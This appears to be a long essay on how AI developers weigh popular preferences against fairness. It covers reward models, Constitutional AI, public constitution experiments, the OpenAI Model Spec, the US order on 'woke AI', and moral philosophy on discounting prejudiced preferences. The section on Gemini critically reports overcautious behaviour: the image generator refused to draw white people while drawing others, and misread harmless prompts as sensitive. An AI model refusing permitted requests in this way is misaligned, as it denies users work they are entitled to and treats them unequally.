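Developers commonly train a chatbot to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which has learned to predict raters' choices. Many of the datasets for this, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), assume the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that the kidney researchers used to score patients. If r is an answer's score, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

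P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a polite letter turning away applicants with foreign names. Answer A is the letter and answer B is a refusal. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model fits their votes best when A's score is 0.405 higher than B's, because ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training changes the odds of the two answers like this:

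new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If both answers were equally likely at the start and β is 1, the trained chatbot writes the letter 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and it writes the letter 98% of the time. Real training doesn't match these figures exactly, but it shifts behaviour in the same direction. A weak penalty turns a modest majority among the raters into nearly uniform behaviour, much as a small difference in likes can make group B nearly invisible on a dating site.

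Even the 60% may be an artefact of discarding ties. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI prepared the ratings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked several answers, and the developers split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties. If 18 of 100 raters prefer the letter, 12 prefer the refusal and 70 rank the two equally, dropping the ties leaves 18 votes to 12, or 60% for the letter. The 70 raters who saw no difference have no influence on that figure, as in a forced-choice survey.

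InstructGPT's raters had to consider whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the training combined all three into one score. They also found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A rater might want the chatbot to avoid taking sides in politics unless somebody asks it to, but can't express that by choosing between two answers.

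### Replacing votes with written principles

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, in place of some human ratings. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. An AI then compares pairs of answers under an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices replace human votes about which answer is less harmful.

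In the landlord's case, a principle against discrimination should lead the AI judge to prefer the refusal even if 60% of people would have chosen the letter. Popular preferences can still influence the chatbot, because Anthropic used human ratings to teach helpfulness, and raters may find a finished letter more helpful than a refusal. The AI judge can also misread a principle. But anyone who dislikes the result can point to the written principle behind it, which is impossible with thousands of unexplained votes.

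### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic's staff had compiled the company's own constitution, partly from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, aiming to represent the country by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it.

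Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the process, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should protect free speech even when the content might be offensive. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

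Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that a constitution couldn't implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They also removed hateful or offensive statements, so any support for them could not affect the result. Part of the correction therefore came before the final count, as in the kidney study. Here the researchers made it themselves, whereas participants' own answers kept race out of the kidney study's next survey.

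Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how similarly they had voted. For each statement, the researchers calculated a consensus score:

consensus = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

They added statements from the top of the list until the public constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This set the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement that 60% of both groups supported would have scored 0.36. Even a statement with 88% support overall could miss the cut-off. For example, if group 1 made up four fifths of the participants and 95% of it agreed, but only 60% of group 2 did, the score would be 0.57.

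Since neither share can exceed 1, every included statement had the support of at least 72.3% of each group. This test is far stricter than majority endorsement, and it excluded principles on both sides of familiar arguments. In announcing the results, Anthropic gave as examples a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A statement that developers should not train the AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) failed because too few people overall agreed with it.

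The score protects groups of people who vote alike, but it can fail to protect people who share a characteristic and are spread across those groups. Suppose 3% of participants are wheelchair users, spread evenly over the two groups. A principle that harmed them could win 90% support in each group, and a score of 0.81, even if every wheelchair user opposed it. The formula would not flag such a principle, though moderators might if it were openly hateful.

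In this case the participants asked for more protection than the company had offered. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and included a principle about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's constitution discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on disability.

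Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. They tested both on the Bias Benchmark for QA, which includes questions that can't be answered from the short text provided. For example, the text might mention a young man and an old man, and the question might be which of them is forgetful. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model scores as biased if its guesses tend to follow the stereotype. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race and religion, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

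The two models performed nearly equally in language and mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful and slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness. Its 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

The bias result is encouraging, but it comes from one model per constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. The public model also more often declined to give political opinions. If it were also more willing to say "I can't tell", its bias score would fall on questions where that is the right answer, but this wouldn't show that it would treat people more fairly when it has to make decisions about them.

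Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to keep rather than putting the public's constitution into its products unchanged. *Decoding Alignment* notes that when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to its own constitution.

### The preferences OpenAI adopted, declined and deferred

OpenAI looked for places where the public disagreed with its existing rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. All could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States. Each reviewed between five and twenty prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

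Participants ranked the answers without reading the Spec. OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec, then compared the two rankings. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on fairness, honesty and objectivity, and most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

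The 80% figure is not the share of people who endorse OpenAI's rules. The company chose the prompts, and the ranking model had learned from human preferences, which could make it agree with people more than the text of the Spec requires. Still, the high agreement on fairness doesn't suggest a large hidden demand for discriminatory chatbots.

OpenAI staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, lists these three main outcomes.

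| What participants favoured | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience, about any party or politician | Adopted | It clarified a rule that already allowed general persuasion |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | The company wanted more research and safeguards |

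According to the summary, "many participants" favoured tailored political content and "a large share" supported erotica, but neither phrase establishes a majority. It is also unclear whether people who ranked such answers highly wanted them for themselves or thought chatbots in general should give them, so the rankings may reflect personal taste rather than moral preference.

OpenAI's refusal on political content depends on the combined effect of many messages, which no single ranking could reveal. One letter that appeals to one voter's worries is harmless, so a participant has little reason to object to it, but a campaign that sends a different letter to each of a million voters could manipulate an election. The Oversight Board's majority made a similar argument about the cumulative effect of Black Pete videos. OpenAI has the advantage that its own software would write the letters, so it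 can refuse without deleting anything a user has said. The ban was also already in place. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a February 2025 Spec rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views.

The study did not ask participants to weigh this risk, or to weigh the freedom to read erotica against the safety of children who might get access to it. Some might have changed their minds if it had. OpenAI never took the final proposals back to them, and it acknowledges that such an automated process may not have enough legitimacy. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica starting in December, but OpenAI then postponed the feature.

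### What the developers' rules say in 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

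In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI told models to apply consistent standards and not to discriminate by protected traits unless the law required it. The document's absolute limits ruled out helping with persecution. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 update with an older version, reported that the absolute limits were unchanged, and judged the two texts similar in philosophy and practice.

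The new Spec is more explicit about user autonomy. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but it may not act as if they had already decided against it. Likewise, the model may not correct a prejudiced request by assuming that the user would reject the prejudice on reflection. It has to state its objection openly, or refuse because of a boundary that OpenAI has set.

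Objectivity remains the default on contested questions. According to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one they would like. A chatbot that inferred a user's politics from earlier conversations and adjusted its answers to match would break this rule even if most users preferred it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec.

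In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the company's reasons and relies more on the model's judgment. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not use it for clearly illegal acts against their users, including illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. Claude should also weigh equal and fair treatment, among other values, when a request might cause harm. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy.

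In political and moral disputes, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should use neutral terms, present the main positions fairly and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even when people don't want to hear it. A factual mistake therefore doesn't become a contested question just because many people believe it, though somebody still has to judge which disagreements are reasonable.

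Both sets of rules would treat acting on the preference of the invented dating site's members differently from talking about it. If the site's owner asked a chatbot to run the ranking and put group B last, the chatbot should decline, certainly where the law forbids such discrimination. If one of the 600 members asked for an essay defending the rule, the chatbot could probably help, as long as the essay didn't dehumanise group B. If another member asked whether the rule was fair, the chatbot could explain the objection to it.

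Basing the refusal on the law makes it easier to defend but does not cover every harmful request. Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for AI behaviour, and allow values to differ beyond it. Choosing dates by ethnicity is legal almost everywhere, so a lawfulness rule alone would not stop a chatbot from helping someone do it. Kazeev and Phan also allow limits on lawful but harmful requests, which need a separate justification.

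### Gemini's false historical pictures

Image generators tend to pick up stereotypes from the captioned internet pictures they are trained on and exaggerate them. In 2023, Bloomberg journalists generated thousands of pictures with Stable Diffusion and found that women made up about 3% of its judges, although the prompt didn't specify gender and about 34% of American judges were women.

Developers can correct this by changing the training pictures, but it is easier to intervene when a user makes a request. In 2022, for instance, OpenAI began adjusting its image generator DALL·E 2 to produce more varied people when a prompt mentioned a person without specifying race or gender. One way is to add words to the prompt before the image model receives it, so that "a judge" becomes "a judge, South Asian woman" in one picture and "a judge, Black man" in the next.

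Google launched image generation in the Gemini app in early February 2024. By its own account, it tuned the feature to show a range of people, but it didn't publish the method. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, suggested at the time that Google might be adding terms to users' prompts or choosing which finished images to display.

Either technique works well for "a judge", because the request leaves the person's sex and ethnicity open, but fails when the context determines them without stating them. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't contain the word "white", so a rule that looks only for explicit mentions of race treats it like a request for a judge. Users posted the resulting pictures of soldiers, along with pictures of America's Founding Fathers, Vikings and popes of various ethnicities. The pictures of soldiers were worse than inaccurate,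 because they showed members of groups the Nazis persecuted serving in Nazi Germany's army.

Users also reported a separate fault, in which Gemini declined to draw white people while drawing people of other races. Google senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote on 23 February that the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range of people. He said the model had also become far more cautious than the company intended, so it misread harmless prompts as sensitive. He said someone who asks for a Black teacher or a white veterinarian should get exactly that.

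By then Google had paused the generation of all images of people. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes to how the company tests and launches products. Google restored the feature in late August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers using English. The company said it had improved its testing, and it continued to block photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

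Nobody had surveyed Gemini's users, so the episode is weak evidence of what most of them wanted. The angry posts don't show that a majority opposed varied pictures of judges. Users who asked for a Viking were making a factual request, not expressing a discriminatory preference that Google had to overrule. The correction applied to them because it couldn't distinguish a stereotype from a historical fact. The error would have been easier to notice and avoid if the chatbot had disclosed that it was varying the people in its pictures and let users switch this off.

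The refusals are harder to excuse than the false pictures. A tool that draws a Black family on request but not a white one treats requests differently by race, which is the kind of thing the tuning was supposed to prevent. Raghavan plausibly attributes this to excessive caution, since developers often train models to avoid racially charged prompts. But a user whose request fails can't see why, and may reasonably suspect that someone intended the unequal treatment.

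### The US order on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Without naming Google, it uses the altered images of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings as its leading example, and blames developers for putting diversity above accuracy. The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, but it doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

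The principle of truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The principle of ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user has prompted them or can readily see them.

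The exception for visible judgments matters in practice because the order lets suppliers meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such things as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the specifications or the test results. A company with a published constitution that favours equal treatment could therefore argue that its judgments are already public. Critics and supporters sometimes describe the order as if it banned such judgments outright.

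On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued instructions giving agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must at least obtain a supplier's acceptable-use policy, documentation for the model and guidance for users, and must have a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. For some purchases they can ask for more, such as details of training, system prompts and tests for bias. Contracts must make compliance a condition of payment. Under the order, a supplier that fails to fix a violation may have to pay for removing its model.

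In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, published a draft contract clause that went further. It repeated the neutrality principle and added that an AI system must not refuse to produce output or analysis because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. A developer can satisfy the disclosure rule by publishing its principles, but under such a clause it could not use them to refuse a federal customer's lawful request.

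### Why people disagree about neutrality

Supporters of the order argue that a government should not pay for a tool that gives its staff distorted information. They have some evidence that the problem extends beyond Gemini. In 2025 the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers by 24 language models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

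This is good evidence of how people perceive the answers, and it is hard to dismiss as Republican resentment because both parties agree. But an answer that both parties find balanced may be false, and on a question of fact where one party is mostly wrong, an accurate answer will look slanted to that party's supporters. The order requires both accuracy and neutrality but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

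Critics object more to the order's definition of bias. The order's description of DEI includes racial discrimination and the suppression of facts, which hardly anyone defends, but also the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both, and a model that explained the evidence for them might follow the truth-seeking principle but appear to break the other principle. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, saw the order as government pressure on speech and urged the heads of the main AI companies to resist it. Companies generally sell versions of the same models to everyone, so terms written for federal agencies could affect what ordinary users get.

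Fisher, Appel and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible, because choosing which facts to include and what to call things favours somebody. They argued that developers can still approximate it, for example by having a chatbot present a range of reasonable views or decline to answer. Declining treats all sides alike but leaves the user without help. The public model in Anthropic's experiment often declined to answer political questions, apparently because the Americans who wrote its principles had asked for objectivity.

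The judges in Bloomberg's pictures are a better test of the disagreement than Gemini's Vikings, since nobody defends the Vikings. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as part of DEI, which on a strict reading covers any adjustment that makes more of the judges women. Yet a generator that nobody adjusts shows women as 3% of judges when the true figure is about 34%, so it fails the order's own standard of accuracy. (The order binds only language models, but agencies can extend its principles to other kinds of AI.)

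One option is to match the real share of women among judges, but that requires choosing between the American figure and the world figure. A user making a poster to encourage girls to study law might prefer equal numbers, while another who wants an illustration of a courtroom in 1900 needs men. Supporters of the order can accept the 34% figure as a correction of bad data. They disagree with its critics about equal numbers, which critics may see as fair treatment and supporters as the kind of preferred outcome the order was meant to keep out.

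## When may a popular preference be discounted?

Developers who refuse a popular request often cite a law or a likely harm. When neither settles the matter, they need another reason to discount the preference. They can argue that satisfying hostility towards other people isn't a benefit worth counting, or that the majority is morally mistaken.

Refusing to count hostile preferences protects a minority from other people's dislike, but not from a majority that stands to gain at its expense. A popular preference is easiest to call a moral mistake when it favors one sex, because the main moral theories agree that a self-driving car should not use sex to decide whom to save. The theories disagree about age, and counting votes can't show which is right.

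### When dislike tips the total

Utilitarians judge a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare, and many economists measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Suppose a platform has 80 users from a majority group and 20 from a minority, and considers a biased ranking rule. Each majority user would gain 1 unit of welfare from a better place in the results, and each minority user would lose 5:

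80 × 1 − 20 × 5 = −20

The rule does more harm than good. But suppose each majority user also gets 0.5 from seeing the others ranked lower:

80 × 1.5 − 20 × 5 = +20

The minority's loss is the same as before, but a utilitarian who counts every satisfaction now has to approve of the rule, only because the majority enjoys that loss.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used a harsher case against utilitarianism, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable and wants it removed. R. M. Hare replied that real people's hatred is hardly ever intense enough to outweigh the minority's suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the hatred doesn't need to be intense if enough people share it. On the platform, a dislike worth just over 0.25 per majority user makes the total positive. Giving hostile preferences less weight doesn't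 solve the problem either. If the majority gained nothing for itself and its dislike counted for only 0.05 per majority user, the total would still be positive with more than 100 majority users for each minority user.

### Harsanyi's exclusion of ill will

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to keep the utilitarian sum without counting everything people happen to want. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Harsanyi doesn't count Ron's actual preference for B. He counts Ron's informed preference for A, which is the one Ron would have if he knew and used all the relevant facts.

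Correcting factual errors removes some prejudice. If majority users want the minority ranked lower because they falsely believe that its members are mostly fraudsters, they might drop the preference on learning the truth. But a person can know all the facts and still enjoy seeing others do badly. Harsanyi therefore also excluded what he called antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, the duty to satisfy other people's wants comes from general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. Malicious people remain members of the moral community and their other preferences still count, but their malice "has no claim for a hearing". In the platform example, excluding malicious preferences removes the extra 0.5 and returns the total to −20.

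This depends on knowing people's motives. Suppose the majority users have nothing against the minority and just enjoy their own group's success. Harsanyi originally treated partiality towards family, friends and associates as an ordinary personal preference. If group loyalty counts in the same way, the extra 0.5 stays in and the total is +20, although the minority is no better off than when the motive was spite. A platform that has only clicks or survey answers can seldom distinguish the two motives. The list also includes resentment, which minority users might justifiably feel towards people who benefit from the rule. Harsanyi later accepted a broader exclusion, proposed by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that doesn't depend on motive.

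### Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences

Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person will enjoy, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. In his example, a White applicant might support a law school's policy of excluding Black applicants because it improves his own chances, or because he has contempt for Black people. Dworkin would count only the personal preference for a better chance.

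Dworkin's reason was that people find utilitarianism attractive because it treats everyone's wishes equally. But if external preferences count, what a person gets depends partly on how much other people like him. Dworkin called this double counting, since the majority influences the result through its wishes for itself and again through its wishes about the minority. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, because it denies equal treatment to the people who hold them. Chang sides with Hart on this point, arguing that the phrase "double counting" only sounds right to someone who has already decided that external preferences shouldn't count.

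Dworkin had a better argument, based on the content of such preferences. A Nazi wants the preferences of "Aryans" to count for more than those of Jews. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences should count equally, and so can't treat the Nazi's view as one more preference to satisfy, because it contradicts the reason for counting preferences at all. Chang objects that this would also exclude preferences based on any other rival to utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories such as John Rawls's. A utilitarian could, without contradiction, believe that a political view is false and still count its supporters' satisfaction. But he would then be acting partly on views he considers baseless, because they are popular. Chang argues instead that an observer with equal concern for everyone would give no weight to an interest based on unequal concern, whether that interest comes from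 loyalty to one's own group or hatred of another.

Dworkin's rule also excludes preferences that come from kindness. Suppose a platform has 80 majority users and 20 minority users, and an accessibility improvement would make each majority user worse off by 1 and each minority user better off by 3. The total is 20 × 3 − 80 × 1 = −20. If each majority user also gains 1.5 from knowing that the others can now use the site, everybody is better off and the total is +100. Dworkin's rule leaves out the 1.5, so under the rule the total stays at −20 and the platform shouldn't make an improvement that every user wants.

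| Source of the extra satisfaction | Total if everything counts | Harsanyi's original rule | Dworkin's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the minority (biased ranking) | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| Loyalty to one's own group (biased ranking) | +20 | +20 | −20 |
| Goodwill towards the minority (accessibility) | +100 | +100 | −20 |

Chang avoids the absurd result by letting unanimous preferences override principles of fairness. Those principles then apply only when someone who would lose from a decision objects to it. The minority would object to the biased ranking, but nobody would object to the accessibility improvement.

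There is still a case for leaving kindness out when people do disagree, because it isn't evenly spread. If most users feel warmly towards wheelchair users and coldly towards people with addictions, counting their goodwill gives one group better service than another with the same need. The philosopher David Sobel argues separately that if satisfying a person's moral convictions always counts as part of that person's own welfare, nobody can knowingly sacrifice their welfare for moral reasons. A majority user who accepts a worse service because it is right has given something up, but the accessibility sum shows a net gain of 0.5 for that user.

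Convictions left out of a sum of benefits can still enter a decision as votes or arguments, and for many of the surveys designers rely on, this is the only sensible way to treat them. Nearly all the preferences the Moral Machine measured were external. A carmaker that applied Dworkin's rule to them would have to discard the wish to save more people along with the wish to save executives, except where users were thinking of their own safety. The rule gives no basis for judging one of those views right and the other wrong.

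A designer can't easily tell from a vote how much of it comes from self-interest and how much from contempt, so Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences is hard to apply. His practical answer was to give people rights that block the kinds of decision most likely to come from external preferences. American employment law works in roughly this way. The court that ruled against the Plainfield nursing home could forbid it to assign staff by race without working out why a resident refused Black assistants.

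### Goodin's reasons for laundering

The political theorist Robert Goodin used the term "laundering" for removing some preferences before a count, and he preferred this to blocking bad results afterwards. A right may stop a majority from humiliating a minority, but a society has already disrespected the minority if it counted the majority's wish to humiliate them as a reason to do so.

Goodin looked for reasons to launder people's preferences that come from those preferences themselves. People's choices may misrepresent what they want, for example because they chose without enough information. They may be willing to give up their wish to interfere with others if others do the same. Some people wish they did not have a certain preference, such as a prejudice they are ashamed of, and a designer who ignores it is doing what they want. A preference can also be implicit in a person's other aims.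 For example, a driver with long-term plans has reason to want a seat belt, even if he says he can't be bothered. Finally, anyone who adds up people's preferences to make a decision presumably cares about all those people, and so has no reason to include a wish to hurt some of them.

A user who is ashamed of his prejudice is an easy case, but one who has thought about it and stands by it is much harder, because the only ground for discounting that clearly applies to him is the one about why preferences are counted, which is close to Harsanyi's argument from goodwill. Goodin tried to extend the argument from implicit preferences even to the sadist. He argued that kicking a man satisfies a sadist more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist implicitly prefers that public policy respect that dignity. The argument is ingenious, but a designer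 who reasons this way could find almost any preference in almost any user.

People also launder some of their own preferences. Goodin cites observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that people's votes on public works often differed from what they had said beforehand, and that they cared more about the good of the community as the discussion went on. A platform might similarly ask majority and minority users to discuss a ranking rule before voting on it. Some would probably change their minds, though others might only learn to hide their reasons.

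### Harm without hostility

None of these exclusions helps a minority if the majority's ordinary gains are large enough. Suppose the platform has 90 majority users and 10 minority users, and nobody dislikes anybody:

90 × 1 − 10 × 5 = +40

Every preference in this sum is personal, as was the White applicant's wish for a better chance of a place at law school, which Dworkin would have counted. A designer who still thinks the ranking rule is wrong therefore can't object to the majority's motives. The designer has to argue that nobody should lose 5 units because of their ethnicity so that nine others can gain 1 each, which is a moral principle the majority may not share.

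### Testing a preference against several theories

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a way to decide between a popular preference and such a principle. They adapt Rawls's reflective equilibrium from one person's reasoning to a collective decision. The public provides the moral judgments, and policymakers compare them with several moral theories without trying to decide which theory is true.

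Policymakers first screen the survey data. They discard answers that depend on mood, on the order of the questions or on irrelevant changes in wording, and check that respondents represent the population and understood what they were asked. They also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues give the example of prenatal testing: fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive one do so. (Women who agree to be tested may differ from those who don't, so some of this gap may not be a change of mind.)

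The next step is to look for reasons that support the preferences left after screening. Citizens' juries may discuss these preferences first, and then a smaller group that can include ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and the people most affected. Participants ask how many serious moral theories and accepted principles support each preference. A preference that several theories support has a strong claim to become policy, because people who disagree about theory can still accept it. One that all or most theories reject should have no influence, however popular it is. The proposal then goes through the normal democratic process. Once cars are on the road, Savulescu and colleagues want auditors to check that the cars' decisions make ethical sense.

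They test this on self-driving cars using three theories. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids trading one person's rights for another's benefit. Utilitarians would save the people with the most future well-being. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they did not know which possible victim they would be.

| Characteristic | Kantians | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Outcome |
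|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Ignore it | Ignore it | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Disability | Ignore it | Depends on its effect on well-being | Possibly count it if very severe | Depends on disputed facts |
| Age | Ignore it | Save the young | Probably save the young if the gap is large | No clear answer |

The case for ignoring sex is straightforward, even if most people want a self-driving car to spare women. A person who didn't know whether they would be the man or the woman would want both to have an equal chance of survival, and utilitarians see no reliable difference between men's and women's future well-being.

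The public seems to favor people without a disability. In a study that one of the three worked on, participants always gave them priority, even when the other person's disability was mild. But whether a utilitarian should agree depends on how much a disability reduces well-being, and Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that most people, including doctors, predict this badly. Oregonians who had never used a wheelchair may have made the same error. A contractualist might give priority to a conscious person over one who is permanently unconscious, but toss a coin between a blind person and a sighted one. The procedure therefore gives firmer grounds for rejecting a preference against people with mild disabilities than for deciding severe cases.

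Moral theories differ on whether age should matter, even when nobody disputes the facts. Utilitarians would usually save a child before an 80-year-old because the child has more life ahead. Contractualists would probably agree, because a person who didn't know which of the two they would be would have more to lose as the child. Kantians would treat them equally, as rule 9 of the German ethics commission requires. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some theories support a widespread preference and others reject it.

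They suggest a compromise in which a car would consider large differences in age but not small ones. The evidence comes from the same study, whose participants chose between infants with different life expectancies. They favoured the infant who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Because the infants were all equally young, this is evidence about remaining years of life. It doesn't show how people would treat an 80-year-old, who might feel devalued by a car's choice because of their age. The compromise also needs a cut-off, and none of the three theories supplies one.

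Another suggestion is to give more weight to the theories that best reflect the public's views. If most people want to save the young, utilitarianism would gain weight, and it would then support saving the young. The public's preference would influence the result twice, once directly and once through the weight given to utilitarianism. This is a better example of double counting than Dworkin's.

The procedure may have a problem with age even earlier, at the screening stage. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data probably robust, because written and pictorial scenarios gave similar results and every demographic group leaned the same way. Neither check tested how people answer when they can choose equal treatment. When researchers offered that option for age, support for it ranged from a large majority to a minority, depending partly on how they described it. By the procedure's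 own standard, policymakers don't yet have a reliable public preference on age to compare with the theories.

### What could make the majority wrong?

If three moral theories all reject a popular preference, that is a good reason to distrust it, but philosophers could all be wrong. Whether a majority can be mistaken at all depends on what moral claims are about.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, warn AI designers against inferring what is right from what people do or believe. They point out that dishonesty isn't ethical just because few people are honest. They also reject the general moral claim that machines ought to reflect the values people are observed to have, which a designer could use to justify the inference. Their reason is that people often cheat and whole societies have accepted slavery.

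Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a majority can be wrong about discrimination just as it can be wrong about the age of the Earth. The designers can be wrong too, and expertise helps less than one might expect, because no one can check whether professional ethicists have more accurate moral intuitions than other people without already knowing the right answers. Kim and colleagues add that experiments have found no marked difference between the two groups' intuitions.

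Other philosophers believe that moral facts exist but that people's attitudes create them. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) discusses theories on which the right answer is whatever a community of idealised advisers would prefer. On these theories, a majority that wants a minority ranked lower is wrong if the advisers, who might be better informed and more impartial than real people, would reject that ranking. But Adler asks whether the advisers might still disagree. If they do, somebody has to combine their conflicting preferences, which is the same problem designers face with real people.

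A majority would be right by definition only if "right" meant "approved of by most people here". On that definition, anyone who opposed slavery while most people accepted it would have been mistaken until public opinion changed, which is hard to believe.

If there are no moral facts, designers can't say that the majority's view is false, but the majority can't claim that it is true either. The size of the majority shows only how common the attitude is. Designers can still point out that the attitude depends on a false belief, or that its holders would object to being treated the same way. If the majority accepts both points and doesn't change its mind, the designers can only say that they are committed to equal treatment and will not build the system. That is a weaker justification than a moral fact would be.

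### How much a majority can prove

If moral questions have right answers, the number of people who hold a view might be evidence for it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about votes between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach the right answer by majority vote, and with enough voters the majority is almost certain to be right. If p is below one half, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong.

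With 101 voters, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are:

P = Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed over k from 51 to 101

C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right.

| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 16% | Under 0.1% |
| 55% | 57% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

In a large survey, a small difference in how accurate individuals are therefore makes a large difference in how accurate the majority is. The majority of the millions of people who used the Moral Machine would almost always be right if each person were slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and almost always wrong if each were slightly less accurate.

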